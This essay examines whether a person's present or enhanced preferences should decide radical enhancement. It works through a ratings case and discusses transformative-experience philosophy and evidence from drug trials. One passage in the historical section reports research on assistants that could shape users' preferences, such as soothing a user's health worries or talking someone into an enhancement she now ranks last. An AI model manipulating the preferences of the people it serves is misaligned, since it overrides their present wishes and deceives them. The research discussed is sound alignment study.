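# Whose preferences count after radical enhancement of human minds: the present person's or the enhanced person's

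## The question, the possible answers and a worked case

Human enhancement is the use of technology to improve capacities that are already healthy. Some enhancements would also change what a person wants, so she would rank the same outcomes differently before and after the procedure. Philosophers disagree about which ranking should decide whether she goes ahead, and the answer also determines what an AI system should do when it acts for her.

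Suppose a woman named Helen asks an AI system to help her choose among three options. She can remain as she is (R). She can take a moderate enhancement (M), which would raise her memory and reasoning to roughly the level of the most gifted people alive. Or she can take a radical enhancement (X), which would extend her memory, reasoning and emotional range far beyond those of any human so far, and would change what she cares about. Suppose too that the AI can predict how she would rate each outcome at each stage, on a scale from 0 to 100.

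| Outcome | Helen now | Helen after M | Helen after X |
|---|---|---|---|
| R: remain as she is | 60 | 50 | 20 |
| M: moderate enhancement | 70 | 75 | 30 |
| X: radical enhancement | 30 | 80 | 90 |

Today, Helen ranks M first, R second and X last. After X, she would rank X first, 60 points above M, and her current life last.

"Present self" and "enhanced self" refer to Helen before and after the change, each with her own ranking. *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, a 2025 paper on well-being and changing attitudes, explains that talk of selves in this sense is a convenient way to distinguish versions of a person who hold different attitudes at different times, and that it implies no theory of personal identity. Putting all three columns on one scale requires a stronger assumption, that a 70 from Helen now and a 70 from Helen after X stand for the same amount of valuing. The philosopher Pettigrew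 (2018) devotes a chapter of *Choosing for Changing Selves* to whether anyone can compare different selves in that way. The assumption matters only when someone adds or compares numbers from different columns.

### Kinds of enhancement

Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, defines enhancement as any technological intervention that increases a capacity which is not diseased, injured or otherwise impaired, whether or not the result stays within the normal human range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) limits the term to biomedical interventions and classifies them by their use, so surgery to strengthen an ankle is treatment for an injured cyclist and enhancement for a healthy one who wants a competitive advantage. The line between treatment and enhancement is disputed in some cases. Vaccines strengthen healthy bodies, and a growing number of biomedical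 scientists regard ageing as a disease, which would make life extension a therapy.

The philosopher Nicholas Agar, whom Blackford quotes, distinguishes moderate from radical enhancement. Moderate enhancement improves significant attributes to levels within or close to what human beings can now reach. Radical enhancement takes them to "levels that greatly exceed what is currently possible for human beings". Agar's benchmarks include Albert Einstein's intellect, Usain Bolt's sprinting and the lifespan of Jeanne Calment, who lived from 1875 to 1997. Blackford allows that people could argue about how to classify a drug that let someone run 100 metres in 9.2 seconds, but not an implant that let someone run like a cheetah.

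Enhancements also differ in which capacity they change. Cognitive enhancement improves thinking, memory, attention or understanding. Motivational enhancement is a chosen change in desires, emotions, self-control or moral dispositions. *What is Transhumanism?*, for example, describes "personality pills" that would help people overcome shyness, get rid of jealousy and feel more empathy. In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) lists cognition and emotion as separate capacities, though he grants that they overlap, and he finds emotional enhancement much harder to define. Most people can agree on what a better memory would be, but whether a new emotional character is an improvement often depends on the judge's values. Helen's case already raises this difficulty, because calling the change in her motives under X an improvement requires first choosing which column to judge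 it by.

### Beliefs, abilities and basic preferences

An enhancement can alter Helen's choices by changing what she believes, what she is able to do or enjoy, or what she wants for its own sake. Only the last kind of change makes the question hard.

A change of belief is the easy case. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), an essay on what an extremely capable AI should aim at, describes a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would grant his request without helping him. If somebody tells him the truth, his request changes but he still wants the diamond, so he has reason to accept the correction by his own present standards. Helen may likewise rate X low partly because she wrongly believes that enhanced people lose touch with their families. Learning the facts would raise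 her present rating, and her present self would have no reason to object.

A change in ability can also change what someone prefers without changing their underlying aims. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) imagines someone who prefers a rollercoaster at twenty and a vintage steam train at ninety. This person wants physical pleasure at both ages, and only the body has changed, so that the rollercoaster now causes faintness and a tight chest. If an enhancement made advanced mathematics easy for Helen, she might spend her evenings on it because she has always enjoyed puzzles.

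A basic preference is one that a person holds for its own sake and that new information alone would not change. Pettigrew's example is Aneri, who is choosing between training as a police officer and working as a conservation officer. Police work leaves very little room for self-direction, and with her current values she would find it frustrating. But people tend to take on the values of their workplace, so she expects that as a police officer she would come to value conformity more, and the job would then suit her slightly better than conservation work suits her now. Her values would change because she worked in the police, not because she learned a new fact about policing or reasoned from her present values.

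Some theorists deny that basic preferences ever change. Pettigrew traces this view to the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker, among others. On this view, every apparent change of preference is like the case of the rollercoaster and the train, with one constant preference underneath. If they are right, Helen's three columns reflect a single set of basic preferences in three different minds, and her only remaining problem is forecasting. Pettigrew replies with an example from his own life, the decision whether to adopt a child. He cannot find any constant preference that would make him want to stay childless before adopting and want to be a parent afterwards. A defender could name something vaguer, such as the wish for a good life, but then the two selves would disagree about what makes a life good, and Helen would still have to decide whose view counts.

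The table leaves out the easy cases. Helen's 30 for X already takes account of everything she can find out in advance. She may be unable to find out some things. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative when it teaches a person something they could not learn without it and also changes their core preferences. Real enhancements would probably mix all three kinds of change. In one of Bostrom's vignettes, a person whose mind grows clearer gives up four hours of television a day for the saxophone and a first novel, and swaps weekends in the pub with old friends for new friends who discuss weightier things. All this happens while the person's capacities are still within the human range. Taking up the saxophone could reflect a change in ability, but leaving the old friends looks more like a change in what the person cares about. Bostrom says the life has improved by any reasonable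 criteria, but someone who now treasures those weekends might not agree.

### Four answers

The simplest answer is that Helen should follow the ranking she holds when she makes the choice. She would take M.

Another answer is that she should follow the ranking she will have after the enhancement, since she will be living with the result. Both of her enhanced selves rank X first, so she would choose X.

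Pettigrew himself proposes giving each self's ratings some weight and choosing the option with the highest weighted average. The result depends on how much weight each self gets.

Others look to idealized preferences, which are what Helen would want under improved conditions such as full information and clear thinking, whether or not she ever reaches them. The table doesn't list these preferences, so somebody would have to work them out.

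Two further proposals would avoid the choice among these four. One is that a single correct ranking exists, whatever any version of Helen thinks. Blackford doubts that the idea of values with such authority over people is coherent. The other, which Pettigrew credits to Edna Ullmann-Margalit, is to ask Helen which preferences she would prefer to have. These higher-order preferences can differ from a person's ordinary ones. Pettigrew's character Giang, for example, values seriousness in everything but wishes he valued it a little less. But higher-order preferences often change along with the rest. If Helen now is glad to have her values, and Helen after X would be glad to have hers, their higher-order preferences conflict too.

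### Preferences she will have and preferences she would have had

"What the enhanced person wants" can mean two things, depending on what Helen chooses. The ratings in the right-hand column are preferences she will come to have if she takes X, but only preferences she would have had if she stays as she is.

*Prudence for Changing Selves* (Bykvist 2006) examines this difference through the case of someone who knows that she will prefer being single if she marries and being married if she stays single. One of its main conclusions is that how a person would have felt about a life had she never led it is irrelevant to what is prudent for her. For Helen, this means that the 20 she would give her present life after taking X does not count against R, and the 30 she would go on giving X if she stayed as she is does not count against X. That leaves each self's rating of the life she herself leads: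 60 for R, 75 for M and 90 for X. *Diachronic or Counterfactual?* calls such figures "diagonal utilities" and describes a theory on which only they matter. They favour X, but each comes from a different self, so the result depends entirely on the common scale. Helen also gives X that 30 today, whichever option she goes on to choose, and a defender of present values can fairly ask why a preference she actually has should not count.

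Helen can't use regret to choose between R and X either. Unlike the person in the marriage case, who will regret whatever she does, Helen would be content with whichever she picked if these were her only options. If she stayed, she would still prefer staying, 60 to 30, and if she took X, she would prefer X, 90 to 20.

Endorsement is a person's approval of a change in her own preferences. It is prospective if she gives it before the change and retrospective if she gives it after. Helen would endorse X retrospectively but does not endorse it prospectively. The 90 may deserve less trust if it is an adaptive preference, one that has shifted to fit her situation. A trait or preference is authentic if it is the person's own, and a preference's authenticity is open to doubt when a procedure has put it there.

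Suppose Helen takes the moderate option, M, which she now ranks highest. She will then rate X at 80 and M at 75, so she will want to go on to X, the outcome she now likes least. After X she will want no further change. A set of values is a fixed point if someone who held it would choose none of the available changes to it. With all three options available, only the values Helen has after X are a fixed point. If M were unavailable, she would stay at R. Whether she ends at R or X can therefore depend on whether a middle step is available. This is path dependence, meaning that the end point depends on the order or kind of steps taken as well as on the starting point.

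### Where the question came from

People hoped that technology would improve human beings long before they worried about whose values to judge the result by. Blackford finds the hope in Condorcet and William Godwin in the 1790s, and in J. D. Bernal's 1929 manifesto, which predicted that people would one day rebuild living bodies and that the species might split. In 1984 the philosopher Jonathan Glover appealed to retrospective endorsement when he suggested that our descendants might be thankful if we decided to boost human cognition. Transhumanists, who favour wide access to enhancement, had to explain why people today should care about values that only enhanced people would hold. Bostrom (2005), in *Transhumanist Values*, borrowed the philosopher David Lewis's answer that something is a value for you if you would want to want it when perfectly acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as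 possible. On that account, some posthuman values may already be ours without our recognizing them. Opponents in bioethics, including Leon Kass and Francis Fukuyama, fear that enhancement technology would undermine human dignity. *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* calls them bioconservatives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the legacy of the twentieth-century eugenics movement tends to put the burden of proof on those who favour enhancement.

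Philosophers who study choice found the same problem in ordinary life. Derek Parfit discussed changing values in 1984, Ullmann-Margalit and Bykvist each published in 2006 on choices that reshape the chooser, and Paul's *Transformative Experience* followed in 2014. Pettigrew took up the subject after more than a decade of indecision about adoption. In AI, the question arose with Yudkowsky's essay, which proposed that a superintelligent system act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown further. Twenty years later, *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) raised it about everyday assistants. In the paper's example, Alice tells her AI to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later tells it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant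 can also influence which preference Alice ends up with. If its developers trained it to maximize her eventual satisfaction, it might do better by soothing her worries about her health than by helping her to eat well. An assistant trained in the same way to maximize Helen's eventual ratings would do best by talking her into X.

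## How existing interventions change what people want

No radical enhancement exists yet, so nobody can check the ratings in Helen's right-hand column against those of a real enhanced person. The nearest evidence comes from people whose wants or temperament changed after ten years of life, an antidepressant or a weight-loss injection. Preferences also shift without any intervention, so a drug's effect can be judged only by comparison with the change that would have happened anyway.

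### Change without any intervention

People don't always give the same answer to the same question, even over a few days. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, including the years of life each patient would gain, their dependent children and their past violent crimes. Each session had 60 pairs, and six of the pairs came up twice in every session. Participants could complete up to five sessions within two weeks. The paper analyses the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

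On average, these people departed from their own usual answer to a repeated pair between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. A person's usual answer is the one they gave at least half the time, so the rate could not exceed 50%, which makes 20% high. Pairs with more trade-offs produced more reversals. A small neural network trained on each person's own answers also had more trouble with the least steady group, with an error rate 16 percentage points higher than for the steadiest group.

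Some of the change may have been more than noise. Among the 196 participants with the steadier answers, decisions came to depend more heavily on whichever features mattered most to them. The participants might have been working out what they cared about, or tired and taking a shortcut. Keswani and colleagues think an AI should ideally follow the first kind of change and ignore the second, but they found that a record of choices doesn't reveal which kind it is. The same caution applies to Helen, whose 10-point preference for M over R is fairly close and might reverse next week. Her 40-point preference for M over X is much less likely to reverse.

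People change more over longer periods, and they tend not to expect it. *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) studied more than 19,000 adults, most of them recruited through the website of a French television show. Participants either described how much they had changed over the past ten years or predicted how much they would change over the next ten. The researchers compared 30-year-olds' predictions for their thirties with 40-year-olds' recollections of theirs, and made the same ten-year comparison at other ages. People consistently predicted too little change in their personality (7,519 people), core values such as security and success (2,717), and preferences such as a favourite food or hobby (7,130).

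In a further study of 170 people, the error affected how much participants said they would pay for a concert. One group would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band in ten years' time. Another group would pay $80 on average to see their favourite band from ten years earlier in the coming week.

One objection is that people might exaggerate how much they have changed, rather than underestimate how much they will. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, complained that the researchers had relied on memories of past selves when they needed data on actual change. The original paper partly answers this with a separate sample of 3,808 Americans who took a personality test twice, roughly ten years apart. On a scale of agreement where 1 would mean no change, their two sets of results scored 0.52. In the French sample, recollected change scored 0.51 and predicted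 change 0.65, so people remembered about the right amount of change but predicted too little. But this comparison covers only personality, and the two samples took different tests. For preferences, the paper's only argument is that people are unlikely to misremember who their best friend was.

Expecting to stay the same may also be sensible in some cases. In *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, adults aged 18 to 40 thought they had become more open and extraverted over the past decade but expected no further change in either trait, which is roughly how those traits develop with age.

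Newer work avoids the problem of memory by following people as they grow older. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change between the ages of 15 and 90, then compared the answers with eight long-running surveys of 166,971 people in four countries. The Americans rated personality traits among the most stable characteristics. In the long-running surveys, these traits changed about as much as self-esteem or life satisfaction, and sometimes more. Average extraversion was 0.78 standard deviations lower at 90 than at 15, and neuroticism, the tendency to experience negative emotions, was 0.40 lower. (Roughly two thirds of people usually fall within one standard deviation of the average.) Since the questions were about people in general, the study doesn't test whether individuals misjudge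 their own futures. But its findings make it harder to assume that Helen's character would stay the same without an enhancement.

### Antidepressants

It is hard to test whether a drug changes someone's temperament as well as lifting their mood. Depressed people tend to describe themselves gloomily, so a lower neuroticism score after treatment may only mean that the depression has eased. To try to separate the two effects, Tang, DeRubeis and colleagues (2009, *Personality change during depression treatment*) randomly assigned 240 adults with moderate to severe depression to the antidepressant paroxetine (120 people), a placebo (60) or cognitive therapy (60). They then compared patients whose depression had improved by the same amount. Those on paroxetine reported 6.8 times as much change in neuroticism as those on placebo, and 3.5 times as much change in extraversion.

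The ratios sound enormous partly because the placebo patients' personalities barely changed. Their depression improved by 1.2 standard deviations, but their neuroticism fell by only 0.18. *Specific Pharmacological Effects of Paroxetine Comprise Psychological but Not Somatic Symptoms* (Schalet, Tang and colleagues, 2016), a further analysis of the same trial, gives a more useful figure. After eight weeks, neuroticism was about half a standard deviation lower on paroxetine than on placebo, after allowing for changes in psychological symptoms. This is conventionally a medium-sized effect, and it is slightly larger than the average fall between the ages of 15 and 90 in the survey data. The comparison is rough, because depressed patients tend to start with high neuroticism and have further to fall.

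The placebo patients could switch to paroxetine after the eight weeks. NIMH's *Effects on Personality May Be Mechanism of Antidepressant Effectiveness* reports that those who switched then showed much greater changes in neuroticism and extraversion than they had on placebo. They knew by then what they were taking, so expectation may have helped. Cognitive therapy also changed both traits, but only its effect on extraversion remained after the researchers allowed for the improvement in depression.

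The evidence is thinner for people who aren't ill, the group enhancement is meant for. Knorr, Vinberg and colleagues (2012), in *Effect of Chronic Escitalopram versus Placebo on Personality Traits*, gave a related antidepressant or a placebo to 80 healthy adults who each had a parent or sibling with a history of depression. After four weeks, neuroticism did not differ significantly between the groups. On the longer of the two questionnaires, neuroticism scores fell by 3 points on the drug and rose by 1 on the placebo, a small gap given that the standard deviation at the start was 21. Agreeableness rose on the drug, but the result was not significant after correction for the number of traits tested.

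This result doesn't rule out an effect of antidepressants on healthy people's personalities. The drug was different from the one in the depression trial, treatment lasted half as long, and several participants had low levels of the drug in their blood. Knorr and colleagues also cite an earlier trial of 51 healthy volunteers in which four weeks of paroxetine increased sociable behaviour and reduced negative feelings. Such drugs could plausibly shift a healthy person's temperament a little, but predicting the effect on any particular person would be mostly guesswork.

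Neuroticism and extraversion are traits, not preferences. Suppose a patient starts accepting dinner invitations after two months on paroxetine. She may now value company more, or she may have wanted it all along and now dread it less. Only the first would change a basic preference, but her extraversion score on a personality questionnaire would rise in both cases.

### Drugs that reduce appetite and craving

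GLP-1 drugs, such as semaglutide (sold as Ozempic and Wegovy), imitate a hormone that helps control blood sugar and appetite. Doctors prescribe them for diabetes and obesity. Some patients who took them to lose weight found they had also lost interest in alcohol. *Adults started GLP-1 drugs—then noticed an unexpected change in one habit* (Gray, 2026) reports a survey of 2,009 American adults, 368 of whom had used one of these drugs. Nearly half of the users who drank when they started the drug said they had cut back within three months. Their recollections can't establish that the drug was responsible, but randomized trials now partly support that explanation.

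In Copenhagen, Mette Kruse Klausen and colleagues gave weekly injections of semaglutide or placebo to 108 people with both obesity and alcohol use disorder, a harmful pattern of drinking that is hard to control. The share of days on which participants drank heavily fell by 41.1 percentage points on semaglutide and 26.4 on placebo, according to HealthDay's *Glucagon-Like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists May Be Treatment for Alcohol Use Disorder* (2026). The drug therefore accounts for about 15 points of the drop, and the rest also occurred on placebo. HealthDay's *Ozempic Can Curb Cravings in Alcohol Use Disorder, Landmark Trial Finds* (2026) reports that the trial ran for 26 weeks and that 88 participants completed it.

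How much people drink is only indirect evidence of how much they want to, and the findings on craving itself are mixed. A review, *GLP‐1 at the Metabolic–Cognitive Interface*, reports that low doses of semaglutide reduced weekly craving. One of the trials behind that conclusion, *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, found no significant effect on depression scores, so the drug may have reduced craving without changing general mood much. The participants drank less in a laboratory session, but another review, *Glucagon-like peptide 1 receptor agonists in substance use disorders*, notes that they had about as many drinking days as the placebo group. An eight-week trial of semaglutide tablets in 50 adults also found lower day-to-day craving, though not every laboratory measure changed, according to a press release, CU Anschutz's *Can Oral Semaglutide Reduce Alcohol Use?*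 (2026). On the trial evidence, Hedrih (2026) writes in *Semaglutide might reduce how much people with alcohol use disorder drink* that participants had fewer heavy drinking days but didn't drink less often, which was the main target, and that the drug did not eliminate the cravings researchers tested for in the laboratory.

Nobody yet knows why the drugs reduce drinking. *When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking*, a 2026 editorial, lists changes in the brain's reward system, weight loss and aversion caused by the treatment as possible explanations, which may act in combination. Which explanation is right matters for Helen's question. If semaglutide works by making wine unpleasant, only the drinker's body has changed, as with Pettigrew's rollercoaster rider at ninety. If it weakens the desire for alcohol itself, it is closer to changing a basic preference. One trial of exenatide, an older GLP-1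 drug, points to the reward system. Exenatide reduced the response to alcohol cues in brain regions involved in reward, though it didn't significantly reduce heavy drinking days across the whole group.

Many of the people in these trials were also seeking treatment. They presumably wished to want alcohol less before they took anything, so the drug helped bring their cravings into line with a higher-order preference they already had, and their present and later selves agreed. Helen, by contrast, gives X a 30 today. A better comparison would be a woman who took semaglutide only to lose weight and then found that she no longer enjoyed long evenings at the wine bar. She chose the drug, but nobody asked her beforehand whether she wanted to stop enjoying those evenings.

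### Psychedelics

Patients typically take psilocybin, the active ingredient in magic mushrooms, in one or two intense sessions with psychological support rather than as a daily pill. In *Effects of psilocybin therapy on personality structure*, patients with depression that had resisted other treatment scored lower on neuroticism and higher on extraversion and openness three months after the therapy began. Of the 30 narrower traits on the questionnaire, 10 had changed even after a correction for multiple tests. The study was open-label, meaning patients knew what they were getting, so it can't separate the drug's effect from their hopes for it.

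A later trial compared psilocybin therapy with escitalopram, the antidepressant that had done little in healthy relatives. *Personality change in a trial of psilocybin therapy v. escitalopram treatment* reports that neuroticism, impulsivity and disagreeableness fell in both groups, while openness rose. The psilocybin group also became less introverted and more prone to absorption, the tendency to become immersed in an experience. Its largest favourable change was a drop in impulsivity of 0.77 standard deviations. The overlap between the two groups is a reason for caution about claims that psychedelics change personality in some special way, since much of the pattern is what one would expect when depression lifts.

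Both studies measured personality traits, and a patient can become more open to experience while keeping the same politics, religion and attachments. Openness could still matter to Helen, because someone who becomes more open after one intervention may find the next one easier to accept. This is speculation, but researchers could test it by asking patients before and after treatment which further changes they would welcome.

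### From patients to Helen

Most participants who received these drugs were ill. When a depressed man starts to enjoy seeing his friends again, the treatment may have restored a preference he used to have. But Helen has no earlier, healthier self for X to restore. The trial in healthy relatives is closer to her situation, and it found no clear change in neuroticism.

The effects are also modest compared with the one Helen faces. A patient can notice a change of half a standard deviation in neuroticism, but nothing suggests that it would lead someone to lower her rating of her present life from 60 to 20. At most, the trials give some idea of what moderate enhancement might do. It would be a mistake to predict X by multiplying a drug's effect by a large number, because an intervention that greatly extends someone's emotional range might not work like a bigger dose of paroxetine.

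In the paroxetine trial, clinicians who weren't treating the patients rated their depression, but the patients rated their own neuroticism. The drug might already have altered the patients' temperament when they gave the later ratings. They may have described the change accurately, or they may have applied different standards than before. Ratings from friends and relatives who didn't know which pill the patient had taken would help settle this.

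Even accurate trait scores couldn't fill in Helen's table. Researchers would have to ask people to rate the same possible lives before and after an intervention, including lives they didn't go on to lead. The kidney study came closest, because it gave the same people the same choices several times, but its participants received no treatment in between.

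## Why people cannot judge a transformative enhancement in advance

Helen's table depends on an AI that can predict how she would rate each life. Without that AI, she would have to fill in the right-hand column herself, and L. A. Paul argues that for some experiences, nobody can do that before having them.

### Paul's argument

In *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, Paul (2019) introduces the problem with a story in which Dracula offers someone her only chance to become a vampire. She has thought about it for ages, toured castles in Romania, and talked to his followers, who think the choice is easy. A friend who has already become a vampire assures her that she will be very happy, but adds that nobody can understand the value of a vampire's life without living it.

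On the usual theory of rational choice, she should give each possible outcome a value, multiply it by the outcome's probability, add up the results for each option and take the option with the highest total. Villiger (2024), in *Transformative Experience*, sets out why Paul thinks she can't. In outline:

1. To work out an option's expected value, a person needs a value for each of its outcomes.
2. Part of that value depends on what the outcome would be like to live through.
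3. To assess that part, she has to imagine living through it.
4. She can't imagine a kind of experience she has never had.
5. So she can't work out the expected value of an option that may lead to one.

The epistemic problem is that only experience can teach a person what a transformative change is like. Paul compares this to describing the colour of the sky to someone who has never seen colour. More facts about vampires would not help someone know what being one is like.

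Becoming a vampire would also change a person's preferences. The friend once found the thought of drinking blood disgusting and now doesn't. So even someone who knew exactly what vampire life was like would have to decide whether to judge it by a human's preferences or a vampire's.

A transformative experience raises both problems, but they can occur separately. Someone who tastes Vegemite for the first time learns something new, but their deepest preferences stay the same. Aneri, the would-be police officer, faces almost only the personal problem, since she can predict fairly well how the job would change her values.

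Paul's main real-life example is having a first child. A prospective parent may know roughly how likely she is to feel joy or stress, but Paul thinks this leaves out the particular character of life as a parent, which many people want to know before they choose it. She could decide on other grounds, such as the good of bringing a child into the world, but according to Villiger, Paul replies that the unknown part of the value might be good or bad enough to outweigh everything known.

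### Applying it to enhancement

Two Oxford bioethicists, Lyreskog and McKeown (2022), in *On the (Non-)Rationality of Human Enhancement and Transhumanism*, extend the argument to cognitive enhancement and to moral enhancement, meaning changes to dispositions such as empathy. They rely on three premises:

- A choice is rational only if the person choosing considers enough relevant information.
- Nobody can get that information before a transformative experience.
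- Some enhancements are transformative experiences or lead to them.

Lyreskog and McKeown conclude that in some cases it may be impossible, even in principle, to choose an enhancement rationally, in the sense of serving one's own values and preferences. Such an enhancement might still be good for society, and they don't want to ban it, since people are free to make other transformative choices, such as becoming parents or flying to the Moon. They suggest giving people considering such enhancements a network of others to help them decide.

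They mean information about both the outcome and how the chooser would feel about it. A change of preferences therefore enters their argument only as something she can't foresee. If Helen could foresee the change and still disliked it, she would have the personal problem even though she wasn't missing any information.

### How much information a rational choice needs

Lyreskog and McKeown support the information requirement with the example of a game show. A contestant who wants as much money as possible must choose between two boxes, one of which holds much more money than the other. One box is orange and fluffy and makes a vague noise, and the other is purple and shiny and makes a loud noise. Until the host reveals that purple boxes always hold the bigger prize, it can't be true that she should choose the purple one.

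That seems right, but it doesn't follow that she would be irrational to take the purple box. Without information to tell the boxes apart, she has no reason to prefer one over the other, so either choice is fine.

The requirement also makes it harder to justify staying the same. Lyreskog and McKeown say a person can rationally decline an enhancement because she knows her present life and her values. But Helen's 60 for R doesn't show that R is better than X unless she also has a figure for X. The two authors acknowledge that someone might raise this objection, and reply that it would need to be shown. If ignorance prevents Helen from ranking X above R, though, it also seems to prevent her from ranking R above X.

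Pettigrew replies that a person can assign a value to an experience without knowing what it would be like. He treats her future utility, the value she will place on an outcome, as one more thing she is uncertain about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* illustrates this with a deliberately simple case. If 95% of new parents would prefer to be childless again, someone deciding whether to have a child should assign a 95% probability to ending up with that preference too.

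Suppose Helen has no forecast for X, but thinks it would turn out in one of two ways. Either she would love her new life and rate it at 90, or she would be miserable and rate it at 10. If the probability of the good result is *p*, the expected rating is

90*p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 10 + 80*p*.

At a probability of 70%, this comes to 66. If we treat the 60 for staying as she is and the 75 for M as certain, to keep the calculation short, X is better than staying but worse than M. It becomes better than M only when *p* exceeds about 81%. Helen needs only a probability to make this comparison, so she never has to imagine life after X.

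The philosopher Ruth Chang makes a similar point in *Transformative Choices* (2015) using the real case of Mike May, who had been blind for 43 years when an operation partly restored his sight. Beforehand, he might have thought there was a 50% chance that seeing would be thrilling, a 35% chance that it would be confusing and depressing, a 10% chance that it would be scary, and a 5% chance of other possibilities. He had felt thrilled, confused and scared before, so he could put a rough value on each.

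The difficulty is in getting the probabilities. The philosopher Sarah Moss argues that someone can learn her own chances from a statistic about a group only if she can rule out being an exception. In her example, half of the people who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do, so a woman who might decline one doesn't know that her own chance is 50%. Helen is worse off, because she has no statistics about X and can't tell which of her traits would make her an exception.

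Even with good statistics, the calculation would address only the epistemic problem. Like the diagonal utilities in the first section, it leaves out the utility of 30 that Helen assigns to X today, so a defender of present values will reject the result whatever *p* is. Pettigrew deals with this separately by weighting earlier and later selves.

### What other people can tell her

Lyreskog and McKeown say that their second premise, that nobody can get the information in advance, is true by definition. It is still unclear how many experiences fit the definition, and whether a person needs to know what something is like before she can value it.

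In some cases, a person clearly doesn't need to know what an experience would be like to judge whether it would be good or bad. As Chang points out, someone can know that a violent trauma would be bad without knowing what it would be like. Paul accepts this about being eaten by a shark, and sets such cases aside. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a pleasant case, in which everyone who looks inside a mystery box has a good experience that they can't describe. It would be perfectly reasonable to look.

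Chang adds that much of what matters in these decisions doesn't depend on how things feel. May could expect greater intimacy with his family and less dependence on other people, and could value both without knowing what seeing was like. This allows a rough estimate, but it may be too rough for Helen. Chang's examples tend to compare a new experience with something dreadful, such as being skinned alive, whereas Helen needs to know whether X is better than M.

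Other people's reports could narrow the range. Paul has since conceded that relying on testimony can sometimes produce a rational choice, but she thinks the chooser usually loses authenticity by doing so. She calls a choice, rather than a preference, authentic when a person imagines each possible future from the inside and values it for herself. Chang replies that a decision is still a person's own if she listened to reliable advice first.

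A more basic obstacle to judging radical enhancement is that nobody has experienced it and can tell others what it is like. Lyreskog and McKeown note that no human has ever had an IQ of 500, so people today are in the same position as people before the first astronauts. Chang accepts that testimony cannot help here. On her account, the only experiences nobody can know about in advance are those that consist solely in using a basic capacity no human has used before, and she thinks becoming a vampire is plausibly one of them.

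It's not obvious that X does. Helen already remembers, reasons and feels, and X would extend those capacities. If it also gave her emotions that no human has had, she could learn little about them from her past. M is much easier to find out about, because the most gifted people alive can describe their lives. But most of them didn't become gifted suddenly, so they could tell her more about living with such abilities than about the change itself.

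Once some people had taken X, Helen could consult them, but their reports would not convey everything. Astronauts have described how seeing the Earth from space affected them, a response known as the overview effect, yet later astronauts still find the experience transformative. Reactions also vary. Buzz Aldrin came back from the Moon with no sense of purpose and struggled with alcoholism for many years.

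The other problem is that the enhancement would have changed the witnesses. Paul warns that vampires have a reputation for manipulation, and that the bite may have twisted their desires. But even honest witnesses would pose a difficulty. If a hundred enhanced people told Helen that they loved their lives, she would have good evidence that she would come to love hers, but much less evidence that the life would suit the preferences she has now.

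Research on ordinary predictions shows how easily the two problems are confused. People with paraplegia, kidney failure or cancer consistently rate their well-being higher than healthy people imagine their own would be with those conditions. The healthy people may be bad at imagining illness, which would be an epistemic failure, or illness may have changed what the patients value. Villiger also cites a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli, which found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes no less accurately than their feelings about familiar ones. This counts against treating transformative choices as uniquely hard to predict. But such research can only cover experiences that someone has already had, and it doesn't show which preferences should count.

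### Which enhancements would be transformative

Lyreskog and McKeown's third premise requires only that some enhancements be transformative, and they say that not all or even most would be. They focus on dramatic increases in intelligence or moral sensitivity, and on "hive minds" that would join several people's thoughts.

Lyreskog and McKeown's argument about moral sensitivity starts from psychopathy. One person with the diagnosis described feeling emotions between zero and two on a dial where most people would be at seven or eight. Giving an extreme psychopath an ordinary conscience would plausibly reveal something entirely new to him and change what kind of person he was. Lyreskog and McKeown infer that an equally large increase in empathy would do the same to someone who starts with an ordinary amount.

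The inference is reasonable for a step that large, though nobody knows whether human empathy can go much further in the same direction or what would happen if it did. The modest drug effects in the previous section give the inference very little support. M might not be transformative for Helen at all. X, which the table describes as reversing her ranking, would meet the personal half of Paul's definition and very probably the epistemic half.

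### Choosing for the sake of discovery

Paul's own solution is to replace the question of whether life as a vampire would be better with the question of whether the person wants to find out what it is like and who she would become. She knows how much she values discovery, so she can answer the new question rationally.

Villiger says that Paul's appeal to the value of discovery found little favour. If the unknown quality of an experience can outweigh every other consideration, critics ask why it can't also outweigh the value of discovering it. It's also unclear why discovery is valuable. If it's valuable because of how it feels, its value is unknown too. If it's valuable for some other reason, Paul needs to explain why that reason is enough when other such reasons aren't. Discovery also doesn't help someone choose between two transformative options, since both would reveal something. Chang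 finds it odd to think of having a child as a way of acquiring knowledge.

Lyreskog and McKeown accept that a person could rationally choose enhancement if her main aim were to explore new states of mind. They add that advocates of enhancement rarely give this as their reason.

Helen already values discovery, so her 30 for X should reflect that. If it doesn't, the figure needs correcting, and if it does, discovery gives her no further reason to choose X. Either way, the proposal relies on a preference of her present self and gives no weight to the enhanced self's approval.

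### Being changed by the choice itself

All these replies assume that the change comes after the decision. Chang calls such decisions event-based, and thinks that ordinary theories of rational choice can handle them. She contrasts them with choice-based transformation, in which making the choice itself changes the person. In one of her examples, a Hollywood plastic surgeon gives up a life of luxury to volunteer as a doctor in a war zone, and the decision may change who she is before she leaves.

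On Chang's view, committing to an option can create a new reason for taking it. Without some limit, anyone could justify anything by choosing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Chang limits this power to cases where a person's other reasons don't settle what they ought to do, and that the idea that the will can create reasons at all is controversial.

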